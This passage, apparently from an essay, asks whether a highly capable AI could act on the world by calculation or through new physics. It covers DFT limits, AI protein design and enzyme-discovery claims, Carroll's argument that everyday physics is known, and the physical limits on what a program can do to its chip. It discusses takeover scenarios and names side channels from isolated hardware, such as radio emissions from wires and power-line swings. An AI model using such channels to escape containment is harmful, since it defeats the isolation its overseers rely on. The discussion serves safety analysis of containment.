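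titotal adds that the two problems differ. Physicists already know the exact equation for electrons and have refined their approximations to it for decades, whereas the older rules for predicting how proteins fold were partly guesswork and probably easier to beat. A network that learns from DFT results also learns DFT's errors. This makes it a faster way to get the same answers, but not a more accurate one. Training it on measured band gaps would avoid that problem, provided that somebody had measured enough of them.

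A model trained on earlier experiments can replace further ones. Biologists usually look for relatives of a known enzyme by comparing sequences, but this stops working when the sequences differ too much. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, researchers in Jennifer Doudna's laboratory combined structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 with older software and found previously unidentified Cas13 enzymes, without first having to determine every candidate's structure in a laboratory.

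### Starting positions and impurities

Even someone who could solve the equations exactly would need accurate starting values. If every bounce in a pinball machine multiplied any error in the ball's position by ten, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, would grow to ten centimetres after nine bounces. A faster computer would not help, because predicting one more bounce would require measuring the starting position ten times more accurately.

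Small errors grow quickly in weather simulations, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. This sensitivity is less of an obstacle to design, because engineers can choose arrangements in which small errors die out, as they do between the logic gates of a chip. A designer of molecular machines would presumably do the same, although nobody knows how much harder that is when heat constantly shakes the parts.

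A missing fact about the material can matter just as much. titotal's calculations are about ideal silicon, but a real block contains impurities. A cubic centimetre of very pure silicon at room temperature has about 10 billion free electrons among its 5 × 10²² atoms. If phosphorus replaces one atom in five million, the number of free electrons rises about a millionfold. An AI can't work out how well a particular block conducts from the equations for perfect silicon. It would have to measure the block, or buy silicon from a supplier who had already measured it.

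### Fewer tests, better chosen

Even when a designer can't avoid experiments, calculation may keep the number small. titotal describes how people in the field use rough calculations to discard most of a large set of candidates, then use slower ones on the rest. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 possible materials would work. A calculation that keeps 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones leaves 80 good and 990 bad. A second calculation with the same error rates leaves 64 good and 99 bad. A laboratory that picks from these at random needs between two and three attempts on average to find a good one, compared with about 100 without the calculations. This assumes that the two calculations' errors are unrelated. If both use LDA, the second may keep the same bad materials as the first.

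The choice of test matters as well. If exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A chemist who mixes half of them together and tests the mixture learns which half contains the right one, and can find it in ten tests by repeating this. (The method fails if another compound in the mixture blocks the effect.)

Cells divide at the same rate however well an AI chooses its tests. A laboratory can run hundreds of tests side by side, but when each round depends on the results of the last, the rounds have to happen in order. Five two-week rounds take at least ten weeks, no matter how quickly the AI plans each one. So the need for experiments usually affects how soon an AI could make something more than whether it could eventually make it. The exceptions are cases where the AI can't get the equipment or can't risk a failed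 attempt.

Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a stranger mixes proteins that assemble themselves into machines, needs designs that work with little or no testing. If a plan has five steps and each has an 80% chance of working untested, the whole plan works about 33% of the time. If the AI can detect a failure at each step and try once more with the same odds, each step works 96% of the time and the whole plan about 82% of the time. titotal estimates a chance above 99% that at least one step of Yudkowsky's plan is too hard to calculate in practice, but says the judgments about individual steps behind this number are guesses.

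One critic replied that if a plan is too hard, the AI will just look for another. titotal answered that this reply could defend any claim, even that a boxed AI could kill everyone with gamma rays in under a minute. That is fair, but the failure of one plan is weak evidence about plans nobody has examined. Another critic pointed out that an AI could reuse what biology has already tested instead of designing everything from scratch.

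The extra time that experiments take matters for safety because experiments are hard to hide. As titotal points out, they need premises, deliveries and staff, and each one gives somebody a chance to notice.

### Designs that people made and tested

Protein design is probably the field where calculation has replaced the most laboratory work, and a test from August 2026 gives some idea of how much laboratory work remains. A binder is a small protein that sticks to a chosen target, as many drugs must. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026), two Claude models designed binders and succeeded on 14 of 15 targets. Enterprise DNA (2026) reported that tests confirmed 354 of the 1,320 designs, or about 27%, and called 10 to 15% typical for the field. Two outside laboratories tested the binders, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed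 working protein binders* notes that Anthropic reported the results itself, without peer review.

Almost three-quarters of the designs failed. If the models had predicted which ones would fail, better designs could have replaced them. A 27% success rate is excellent when a laboratory can test hundreds of proteins at once, but it would be useless to someone who had to get a chain of ten new proteins right on the first attempt.

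In the same research, Claude wrote a report on a chemical analysis in under 25 minutes, whereas the laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement. This comparison overstates Claude's speed advantage, because a chemist doing the work by hand needs only 30 minutes to an hour per sample. The rest of the four days was presumably mostly waiting, and somebody still had to take the measurements.

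Researchers have also built more ambitious designs. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* describes a new enzyme that binds to DNA and cuts it. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* reports on whole genomes that an AI model generated for bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the viable phages differed enough from all known phages to count as new species. These designs go well beyond predicting shapes, because the enzyme has to cut DNA and the viruses have to reproduce. But they came from a field with an enormous supply of natural examples, which designers of machines unlike anything in nature would not have.

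Automated laboratories could shorten the wait between a design and its test. Software chooses a sample, robots make it, instruments measure it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Adaptyv Bio, a company with a commercial interest in such work, argues that AI models need this loop to build useful tools in biology.

The loop can also produce mistakes quickly. In 2023, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California ran for 17 days, and its team reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds chosen with the help of calculations. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and argued that none of the compounds was new. They thought that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the calculations had predicted a crystal with its atoms in a strict order, but the robots had probably made a known version in which some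 of the atoms were mixed at random. The software that interpreted the X-ray patterns hadn't detected the difference.

Biology experiments are harder to automate than mixing powders. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots aren't close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

### The enzyme dispute of September 2026

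Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Researchers first noticed it as an odd pattern of repeated DNA. Anthropic's agents found another pattern of repeats in the DNA of unusually large phages.

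*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes a search by AI agents through 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search took 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and carried out each task, and another reviewed it. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes and filed 19 reports. In one report, an agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see repeats "by eye". The company named the find ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme's gene, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats.

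Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, says he first came across the enzymes in 2022. In 2023, a company he had advised filed a patent that included them. His group, which called them "jumbotrons", had not yet published its findings, but he had shared drafts of a paper and of his dissertation with Claude while using it for work.

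Anthropic described Claude's main contribution as linking the enzyme to the array of RNA molecules and the partner protein. Mestre says his group had made that link more than a year earlier. Another researcher, Seth Shipman, confirmed that Mestre had been discussing these systems with colleagues for years. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper that had already described such an enzyme in a phage called MarsHill, along with a neighbouring stretch of DNA that doesn't code for a protein.

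Mestre first worried that Anthropic had trained Claude on his conversations. Anthropic denied this, and said that its biologists had no access to the conversations and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre later told CNN that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He now thought it more plausible that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. According to Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic had not published its exact prompts.

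Yoon and colleagues have some evidence on their side. Their session records show the model examining the DNA directly, and they traced its recognition of the pattern to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. The model therefore probably did detect the repeats in the DNA it was examining. This evidence doesn't explain why the model was looking there, which is what Mestre questions.

Both groups found these enzymes by searching DNA sequences that other people had collected, not by calculating from the laws of physics. Both also analysed data from the same 2022 experiment, which measured the RNA in infected bacteria. In those data, the repeats accounted for up to 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's scientists then put the repeats into *E. coli* and confirmed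 that they produce small RNA molecules. Human scientists do all the company's experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They have not yet shown that the enzyme is active, and they don't know what the system does.

A second project went further in the laboratory. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped protein particles found in animal cells, and their function is still unknown. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein, and found some in bacteria and phages. Its scientists put genes for the candidates into *E. coli*. They were able to purify protein from fifteen of them, and the company says seven of those assembled into vault-like particles. The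 unfamiliar host cell may partly explain the failures, but sequence similarity was clearly not enough to predict which proteins would assemble. Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, said the search results were no surprise, because earlier studies had pointed to such proteins. He thought the real advance was the experiments showing that the particles form.

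## Why new physical laws are not expected at everyday energies

People who design proteins or search DNA for new enzymes take the known laws of physics for granted. Anyone who thinks a program could reach "unknown physics" through its own chips must assume that those laws are incomplete in a way that matters at the temperatures and voltages of an ordinary computer.

The physicist Sean Carroll, in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), makes a careful case that they aren't. "Supervenes" is a philosopher's term. A newspaper photograph supervenes on its dots of ink, because nobody can change the picture without changing some of the dots. Carroll argues that everyday life, including biology, chemistry and technology, supervenes in this way on a theory that physicists already have. We can put the argument in six steps:

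1. Everyday objects consist of particles, and an object can't behave differently unless its particles do.
2. At low enough energies, any theory that respects quantum mechanics and relativity, and in which distant experiments don't disturb each other, looks like a quantum field theory.
3. Such a theory is reliable below a certain energy, whatever happens above it.
4. Particles in everyday life have energies below about 10⁹ eV, and experiments have tested the best current theory up to about 10¹¹ eV.
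5. If an unknown particle or force acted on ordinary matter strongly enough to make a difference in everyday life, experiments would already have found it.
6. Physicists therefore know all the laws that underlie everyday life.

The conclusion is only about underlying laws. When Carroll made the same claim on his blog, readers objected that nobody understands turbulence, photosynthesis or consciousness. He replied in *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood* that someone can know the rules of chess without being a grandmaster.

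### The theory and its ingredients

A field is something that has a value at every point in space, such as the electromagnetic field. In quantum field theory, particles are ripples in fields, and quantum mechanics allows only whole numbers of these ripples. A photon, the particle of light, is a ripple in the electromagnetic field, and an electron is a ripple in the electron field.

The Core Theory describes an atom with only a few of these fields. Two kinds of quark make up the protons and neutrons in the nucleus, gluons hold the quarks together, and the electromagnetic field binds the electrons to the nucleus. The Higgs field gives electrons their mass, and the weak force allows some nuclei to decay. The theory also includes gravity. Carroll took the name "Core Theory" from Frank Wilczek's *Physics in 100 Years* (2015). Wilczek complained that physicists use "Standard Model" for several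 different things, and he thought it perverse to leave gravity out of an inventory of established physics.

Physicists can include gravity even though they don't have a complete quantum theory of it, because applying quantum rules to weak gravity gives sensible answers. For example, the quantum corrections to the pull between two apples are far too small to measure. Difficulties arise at enormous energies and in places such as the centres of black holes.

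### How a theory can include its own limits

Newton's formula for gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², doesn't show where it stops working. Physicists now know that its errors depend on GM/rc², where M is the mass of the attracting body, r is the distance from its centre and c is the speed of light. This number is about 0.000000025 at Mercury's distance from the Sun and one half at the edge of a black hole. But c doesn't appear in the formula, so nobody in 1700 could have used the formula to work out its limits. People had checked it against the planets and assumed it would hold elsewhere.

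Physicists can use an effective field theory to estimate how its own errors change with energy. The estimate relies on a link between energy and distance. In quantum mechanics, a particle with more momentum has a shorter wavelength, and a probe can't reveal details smaller than its wavelength. An energy of 10¹¹ eV corresponds to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly a thousandth of the width of a proton, so a probe at that energy can't resolve what happens at much smaller distances.

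A theory can be accurate even when its users don't know what happens at the smallest distances. For example, an engineer who wants to know how fast water will flow through a pipe needs the water's density and viscosity, and can measure both without knowing about atoms. The details of the atoms affect the flow almost entirely through those two numbers.

Unknown physics at short distances alters the masses of the known particles and the strengths of their interactions, but physicists measure these quantities, so the measured values already include its effects. Adlam (2024) describes this procedure, called renormalisation, in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*. The measured values depend on the energy of the experiment. For example, the number that gives the strength of electromagnetism is about 1/137 in atoms and about 1/128 near 10¹¹ eV.

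Once physicists have measured these numbers, the remaining effects of unknown physics take the form of extra terms in the theory's basic formula, which is called the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{known}}+\frac{c_5}{\Lambda}O_5+\frac{c_6}{\Lambda^2}O_6+\dots$$

Here Λ is the cutoff, the energy at which the unknown physics becomes important. Each O is a combination of the known fields, and each c is a number without units, usually not far from one. The powers of Λ are there because we can only add quantities with the same units. In the units particle physicists use, every quantity is a power of energy, and the Lagrangian has units of energy to the fourth power. O₆ has units of energy to the sixth power, so we have to divide it by the square of an energy, and the only new energy available is Λ.

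In an experiment at energy E, the first extra term is therefore smaller than the known ones by a factor of about E/Λ, and the second by about (E/Λ)². Chemical reactions involve around 10 eV per electron. If unknown physics starts at 10¹¹ eV, the second factor is

$$\left(\frac{10\ \text{eV}}{10^{11}\ \text{eV}}\right)^2=10^{-20}.$$

Even at 10⁹ eV, the top of Carroll's everyday range, it is only one part in 10,000. If experiments at high energy find no deviation from the theory, deviations of this kind at lower energies must be smaller still. Carroll is extending a theory from high energies to low ones, which is much safer than what Newton's followers did when they extended his law to stronger gravity and higher speeds than anyone had tested.

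A suppressed effect can still be noticeable if nothing else produces it. In the 1930s, Enrico Fermi used a term like the one with O₆ to describe beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton. The cause turned out to be the W boson, which has a mass of about 8 × 10¹⁰ eV and which physicists first produced in 1983. A typical beta decay releases about 10⁶ eV, so the suppression factor is about 10⁻¹⁰. People still discovered radioactivity in 1896, because radioactive nuclei would not otherwise have changed.

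An undiscovered heavy particle might likewise be detectable at low energies if it causes something the Core Theory forbids. One example is proton decay, which Wilczek expects physicists to observe within a century. But experiments have shown that a proton lasts more than about 10³⁴ years on average, if it decays in the way the simplest theories predict. At that rate, a human body would lose about one proton every 400,000 years.

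### Why energy per particle is what counts

Carroll's thresholds apply to the energy of each particle, so everyday objects can have a large total energy without approaching them. A baseball thrown at 40 metres per second has a kinetic energy of about 116 joules, or 7 × 10²⁰ eV, which is about 50 million times the energy of a collision between two protons in the Large Hadron Collider. But the ball contains nearly 10²⁶ protons and neutrons, so each has less than a hundred-thousandth of an electronvolt. When the ball hits a bat, none of its particles probes distances that physicists haven't explored.

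Most everyday processes involve energies far below 10⁹ eV per particle. A photon of visible light has about 2 eV, and a particle at room temperature has about 0.03 eV of thermal energy. Even splitting a uranium nucleus releases only about 2 × 10⁸ eV.

Cosmic rays are an exception. They create muons, heavy relatives of the electron, in the upper atmosphere, and about one muon passes through an outstretched hand every second. A typical muon has an energy of about 4 × 10⁹ eV, which is above the everyday threshold but well within the range that colliders have tested. A few cosmic rays have much more energy than any collider can supply. These have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, but no one has found an everyday phenomenon that needs new physics to explain it.

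Energy per particle could be a misleading guide if an effect grew with the number of particles, as gravity does. Gravity between two protons is about 10⁻³⁶ times as strong as their electrical repulsion, but it holds people on the ground because every atom in the Earth attracts them, while positive and negative charges mostly cancel. An unknown force could add up in the same way, so physicists also have to look for one directly between large objects.

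Quantum mechanics might also work differently for large objects. Some physicists have proposed that a random process, too rare to notice in a single atom, makes large objects settle into definite positions. This would be a new law at everyday energies, and its effect would depend on the amount of matter. The process would also shake matter slightly, producing heat and X-rays. Experiments have looked for these effects and found none, which rules out some versions of the proposal. Even if one of the remaining versions is correct, the process would be hard to control because it is random.

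### Particles that would have shown up in colliders

Suppose an unknown particle X can bounce off electrons, which is about the least it would have to do to affect ordinary matter. Quantum field theory ties this process to another one through a rule called crossing symmetry. If we move a particle from the "before" side of a reaction to the "after" side, or the other way round, and replace it with its antiparticle, the same mathematical expression describes the new reaction:

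$$e^-+X\to e^-+X\qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad e^-+e^+\to X+\bar X.$$

In the reaction on the right, an electron and a positron, the electron's antiparticle, collide and produce an X and an anti-X. The two reactions happen at different rates because their energies differ. But if X affects electrons at all, electrons and positrons that collide with enough energy must sometimes produce it, and they generally produce it more often if the effect is stronger.

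The Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP), which ran near Geneva from 1989 to 2000, reached a collision energy of 2.09 × 10¹¹ eV. It could therefore make pairs of particles with masses up to about 10¹¹ eV each. Some new particles might have left the detectors unseen, as neutrinos do, but physicists could still count them indirectly.

They did this with the Z boson, a heavy particle that can decay into any lighter particles affected by the weak force. LEP produced millions of Z bosons. Each additional kind of neutrino would give the Z another invisible way to decay, which would shorten its lifetime and reduce the rate of visible decays at the collision energy that produces the most Z bosons. The rate measured at LEP implies 2.9840 ± 0.0082 kinds of light neutrino, the figure Carroll cites.

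The measured number of neutrino types has since changed slightly. To count neutrino types, physicists also need to know how many collisions took place, and *Beam-beam effects on the luminosity measurement at LEP* (2019) identified a bias in that measurement that the LEP experiments had not taken into account. In *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP*, Janot and Jadach (2019) then recalculated the rate of the reaction that the experiments had used as a reference. With both corrections, the result is 2.9963 ± 0.0074, which is half a standard deviation below three. The old figure was about two standard deviations below three.

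A fourth ordinary neutrino would have added almost exactly one to the count, more than 130 times the uncertainty. The measurement rules out any such neutrino with a mass below about 4.5 × 10¹⁰ eV, half the Z's mass. The Z decays into other kinds of invisible particles, if at all, at most about 1% as often as it decays into one kind of neutrino.

The count can't exclude a particle that doesn't interact with the Z, and collisions produce a particle too rarely to notice if it hardly affects electrons. The axion, which Wilczek also expects physicists to find within a century, might be such a particle. It could be far lighter than an electron, so the calculation with E/Λ doesn't apply to it. Its interactions would have to be extremely weak instead. A light particle like this can carry a force over a noticeable distance, and physicists have other ways to look for such a force.

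### How strong a fifth force could still be

The range of a force is inversely proportional to the mass of the particle that carries it, and a particle of 1 eV gives a range of about 0.2 micrometres. According to Carroll, experiments show that any new force with a range above 0.1 millimetres must be weaker than gravity. A force with a range of one micrometre could be up to 10⁹ times as strong as gravity, but that is still only about 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism.

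The best tests of gravity at a fraction of a millimetre use a torsion balance, like the one Cavendish used. In *New Test of the Gravitational 1/r² Law*, Lee, Adelberger and colleagues (2020) hung patterned platinum discs on a wire and rotated similar discs underneath, with a gap as small as 52 micrometres. As the patterns moved past each other, gravity twisted the wire back and forth. A thin metal membrane between the discs blocked electrical forces. The twists matched Newton's law, so a new force as strong as gravity can't have a range above 38.6 micrometres.

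*Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, 2026) reviews the limits on new forces at all distances. At a few centimetres, a new force must be less than a ten-thousandth as strong as gravity. Below a micrometre the experiments get much harder, because uncharged metal surfaces attract each other through a quantum effect called the Casimir force, which no shield can block. One group dealt with this problem by covering strips of gold and silicon with the same thin layer of gold. The Casimir force was then nearly the same over both materials, while a force that depends on mass would have been stronger over the gold strips, because gold is denser than silicon.

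A newer limit comes from neutron stars, the collapsed cores of dead stars. If colliding protons and neutrons emitted an unknown light particle, it would escape and carry away heat. *Leading bounds on micro- to picometer fifth forces from neutron star cooling* (Fiorillo, Lella and colleagues, 2025) compared simulations of this cooling with the brightness and age of five neutron stars, most of them about half a million years old. There was no sign that the stars had lost extra heat. This limits the force such a particle could carry between protons and neutrons to about 4 × 10¹⁰ times gravity, a limit more than a hundred times tighter than earlier ones at most of the distances involved. Uncertainty about nuclear forces could change the result by up to a factor of about nine.

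The table compares the limits with gravity and with the electrical force between two protons, for distances well within the range of the new force:

| Range of the new force | Maximum strength relative to gravity | Maximum strength relative to the electrical force | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few centimetres | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴⁰ | Torsion balance |
| 39 micrometres | 1 | 10⁻³⁶ | Torsion balance |
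| 1 micrometre | 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | Earlier laboratory tests |
| 0.2 micrometres to 2 nanometres | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ | Neutron stars |

A new force a billion times stronger than gravity, with a range of one micrometre, would do very little. If two silicon cubes, each a micrometre wide, had their centres a micrometre apart, the force would pull them together with about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ newtons, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the weight of either cube. A single extra electron on each cube would push them apart almost a thousand times harder.

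Laboratory limits on new forces are much looser at the size of atoms. Murata and colleagues estimate that measurements of atomic energy levels allow a new force up to about 10³⁰ times stronger than gravity. Even a force that strong would be less than a billionth of the electrical attraction between an electron and a proton.

Gravity might also be stronger than expected at short distances if space had extra dimensions too small to notice. With two such dimensions, LHC results imply that gravity could depart from Newton's law only below about 4 micrometres. If the departure began at that distance, gravity between two protons a ten-billionth of a metre apart would be 1.6 billion times stronger than Newton predicts, but still only about 10⁻²⁷ of the electrical force between them.

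### A folk theorem about low energies

All these limits assume that any new physics takes the form of additional particles or forces within a quantum field theory. Steven Weinberg, who helped develop the Standard Model, gave a general reason to expect this. He argued that if a theory obeys quantum mechanics and relativity, and if experiments far apart don't affect each other's results, it will look like a quantum field theory at low enough energies. He called this a "folk theorem", meaning that experts believe it but nobody has proved it in a precise form.

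Carroll doesn't claim a proof either. One of Weinberg's assumptions could fail, and some physicists suspect that the last one does fail in quantum gravity. If it also failed at everyday energies, ruling out many new particles would be only weak evidence against new effects, because such an effect might not involve a particle.

Physicists don't have to rely on the theorem alone, because they have tested quantum field theory directly. For example, its prediction for the strength of the electron's magnetism agrees with measurement to about one part in a trillion. A failure of Weinberg's assumptions would have to noticeably affect ordinary matter without showing up in such experiments. That is possible, but nobody has found any evidence of it. Carroll says in his blog post that a single everyday phenomenon that requires a violation of the Standard Model or general relativity would refute him.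 In 1900 it would have been easy to find something that the physics of the time couldn't explain, such as why the Sun shines or why tables are solid.

### Whether the large always depends on the small

Carroll's argument also requires electrons to obey the same equations in every setting, whether they are in a rock or a human heart. Adlam questions the more general assumption behind this, that what happens at large scales depends entirely on what happens at smaller ones.

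She bases her doubt on how renormalisation connects descriptions at different scales. Physicists normally use it to derive long-distance descriptions from short-distance ones. Adlam argues that they can also go in the other direction, except at certain special points. If so, the mathematics doesn't show that small scales are more basic than large ones. The behaviour of fields at tiny distances might instead follow from constraints at larger ones, in which case there may be no complete theory of the smallest distances to find.

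She calls this a reason for doubt but says it is not conclusive. Other philosophers disagree about whether the step can be reversed. Adlam quotes Rivat, who thinks it can't be reversed in effective field theory, because going to longer distances discards information about shorter ones.

Even if Adlam is right, her argument weakens Carroll's less than one might expect. An effective field theory describes what happens at the scales where people have tested it, and a different account of why it works there doesn't change its predictions. For new physics to appear in a large object, the object's arrangement would have to make its electrons disobey the Core Theory. Adlam doesn't propose this, and her argument concerns regimes where quantum field theory matters and much about the smallest distances is still unknown. But her paper does show that the first of Carroll's six steps is an assumption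 about nature and doesn't follow from the mathematics of field theory.

### Tests inside conscious beings

In *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020), the physicist Don Page raises the more specific objection that there is almost no direct evidence that the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. Physicists do very few fundamental experiments inside them.

A conscious experience seems to contain many pieces of information at once, so Page thinks it must depend jointly on many atoms in different places. If whatever links these atoms to the experience also acted back on them, he suggests, a signal might cross the relevant part of the brain faster than light. He estimates that the signal would arrive between 10 attoseconds (10⁻¹⁷ seconds) and 300 picoseconds early, depending on the size of the region. His guesses for the energy involved, which he calls extremely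 crude, range from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000 eV.

This would violate Weinberg's assumption that distant events don't affect each other, and it would happen at low energies. No collider experiment could exclude it. Page himself thinks such an effect is improbable and regards its absence as the simplest possibility.

Carroll gives a general reply in a blog post. Scientists compare hypotheses, and he writes that the hypothesis that brains are complicated objects that obey known physics is "enormously far in the lead". Nobody understands consciousness, but that isn't evidence that the atoms in a brain follow special rules. There is also more indirect evidence that brains obey known physics than Page's remark might suggest. MRI scanners image living brains by applying magnetic fields and radio waves to their hydrogen nuclei, and they rely on those nuclei responding as they do in a bottle of water. The scans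 don't test for signals that arrive a few picoseconds early, so Page's gap remains, but it is small. Early signals would also be of little use to a program unless the program was conscious and its hardware had the same effect.

### What the argument leaves open

Physicists know that the Core Theory is incomplete. Galaxies rotate as if they contained far more matter than anyone can see, and the Core Theory has no particle that fits this dark matter. But dark matter is so sparse near the Sun that, if it is spread evenly, the Earth contains less than a kilogram of it at any moment. Carroll also lists dark energy, the Big Bang and the imbalance between matter and antimatter among the unsolved problems.

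The effects of quantum gravity should become strong at around 10²⁸ eV per particle, about 10¹⁷ times the highest energy at which Carroll considers the Core Theory tested. A theory that explained what happens at those energies might change how people think about space and time without changing any prediction about how a battery behaves.

Future technology could go beyond everyday energies if somebody built the equipment. Colliders already do, but most of the particles they discover don't last long enough to be useful. A Higgs boson decays after about 10⁻²² seconds, which is too short for even light to cross an atom. Muons last much longer, about two millionths of a second, and archaeologists have used muons from cosmic rays to search for hidden chambers in the Great Pyramid. Carroll's argument doesn't rule out an unknown particle that is heavy, stable and useful. But making one would require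 an accelerator or a natural source of very high energies, and working with it would require suitable detectors.

The argument doesn't settle the open questions in any higher-level science, even at ordinary energies. Carroll's examples of what people don't understand include the weather, cancer and high-temperature superconductors. The first of these superconductors to work in liquid nitrogen, a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen discovered in 1987, becomes superconducting below about −180 °C. Physicists already had the equation for its electrons, but they still don't agree on why it superconducts.

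## What a program can do to the chip it runs on

The electrons in a processor obey the same equations as those in a superconductor, so a chip could also do things that nobody has predicted. The radical version of the argument needs more than that. A program has to produce an effect that reaches matter outside the computer, and it has to discover the effect by running instructions on ordinary hardware. The case against this has four premises:

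1. A program chooses only which transistors switch and when.
2. The energies and fields that this switching produces lie deep inside the range that physicists have tested.
3. Particles respond only to the fields where they are, so no special pattern of switching can bring a different law into force.
4. Digital logic discards small deviations, so a program could not notice an anomaly or search towards one.

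If premises 1 to 3 are true, a program can't cause any effect on its chip that needs new physics. If premise 4 is also true, the program couldn't find such an effect even if one existed. The argument is not a proof, because premises 1 and 4 describe how people build computers, and a few experimenters have built circuits for which both are false.

### What a program can choose

An instruction such as "add these two numbers" moves charge on and off thousands of tiny wires, along routes that the chip's designers fixed. A program's instructions and data determine which of those wires rise or fall in voltage in each clock cycle. The program can't hold a wire halfway between the voltages for zero and one, and it can't change a transistor's shape or material.

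Premise 1 is slightly too strong. With enough privileges, software on many computers can also change the chip's clock speed and supply voltage, within the manufacturer's limits. A program can also move a little matter inside the chip, because the current in a very thin wire gradually pushes metal atoms along. Over several years this can wear a chip out. But ordinary software, such as a video editor, moves atoms in much the same way, and the atoms stay inside the host hardware.

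### The energy of one electron

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. If k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the temperature, the minimum at room temperature is

$$E=kT\ln2\approx8.6\times10^{-5}\ \tfrac{\text{eV}}{\text{K}}\times300\ \text{K}\times0.69\approx0.018\ \text{eV}.$$

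Real chips use far more. Charging a wire of one femtofarad to 0.8 volts takes about 4,000 eV from the power supply, but some 5,000 electrons share it. Each gets only 0.8 eV, which is small even by the standards of chemistry:

| Event | Energy |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at room temperature (theoretical minimum) | 0.018 eV |
| One electron crossing a processor's supply voltage | under about 1 eV |
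| Breaking one bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 eV |
| An alpha particle from traces of uranium in a chip's packaging | about 5 × 10⁶ eV |
| A typical cosmic-ray muon at ground level | about 4 × 10⁹ eV |

A single electron in a processor lacks the energy to break a carbon bond. Voltages are higher in other parts of a computer, roughly 20 volts inside flash memory and several hundred in a power supply. An electron in the power supply might therefore gain a few hundred eV, which is still millions of times below Carroll's everyday threshold of 10⁹ eV.

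Natural radiation also provides a version of the experiment on every chip. About one muon a minute passes through each square centimetre of a horizontal surface, so around four million a year cross a processor with an area of eight square centimetres. Each has about five billion times the energy that an electron gains from the supply voltage. In the 1970s, chip makers found that alpha particles from the chips' packaging were flipping bits in memory. The flips were the ordinary result of charged particles knocking electrons loose in silicon.

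An electric field can be strong even when the voltage is low, because its strength is the voltage divided by the distance. One volt across a gap of 10 nanometres gives

$$\frac{1\ \text{V}}{10^{-8}\ \text{m}}=10^{8}\ \text{V/m}.$$

The electric field between the chip's wires is about 30 times the field that makes a spark jump through air. The electron in a hydrogen atom sits in a field about 5,000 times stronger than that, and the most intense lasers produce fields millions of times stronger. The space between the wires is therefore not a promising place to look for unusual fields, since every atom on the chip contains stronger ones.

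### Hundreds of megawatts

A large data centre draws as much electricity as a city, but each electron in its chips gains little energy. Suppose the chips use 500 megawatts at 0.8 volts. About 4 × 10²⁷ electrons then cross that voltage every second, and each gains 0.8 eV. Doubling the power at the same voltage doubles the number of electrons but doesn't change the energy each one gains.

CERN, the laboratory near Geneva that runs the Large Hadron Collider, uses about 200 megawatts at its peak, less than this data centre. The collider reaches high energies by adding energy to the same few protons again and again. They circle a 27-kilometre pipe that contains almost no air, and pass the accelerating equipment more than ten million times. An electron in a chip's wiring travels only a few tens of nanometres before it hits a vibrating atom or the wire's boundary and loses its energy as heat. No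 program can change that, because these obstacles are part of the wire.

Software can still make use of many wires together, because the radio waves from thousands of wires add up if their currents switch in step. Researchers have made ordinary computers with no transmitter attached send data by radio to a receiver they had set up nearby. At three gigahertz, each photon of such a signal has an energy of about 0.00001 eV. Adding photons makes the signal stronger but doesn't change the energy of each one.

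The power line is a more serious route. When thousands of chips start and stop work at the same moment, a data centre's demand can swing by many megawatts, which can disturb the local electricity grid. Electrical engineers understand this effect, and operators of large computing jobs have to smooth the swings. Someone who wants to isolate a very capable AI should therefore treat the power supply as a possible output channel and fit batteries and filters.

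### Why no pattern is a password

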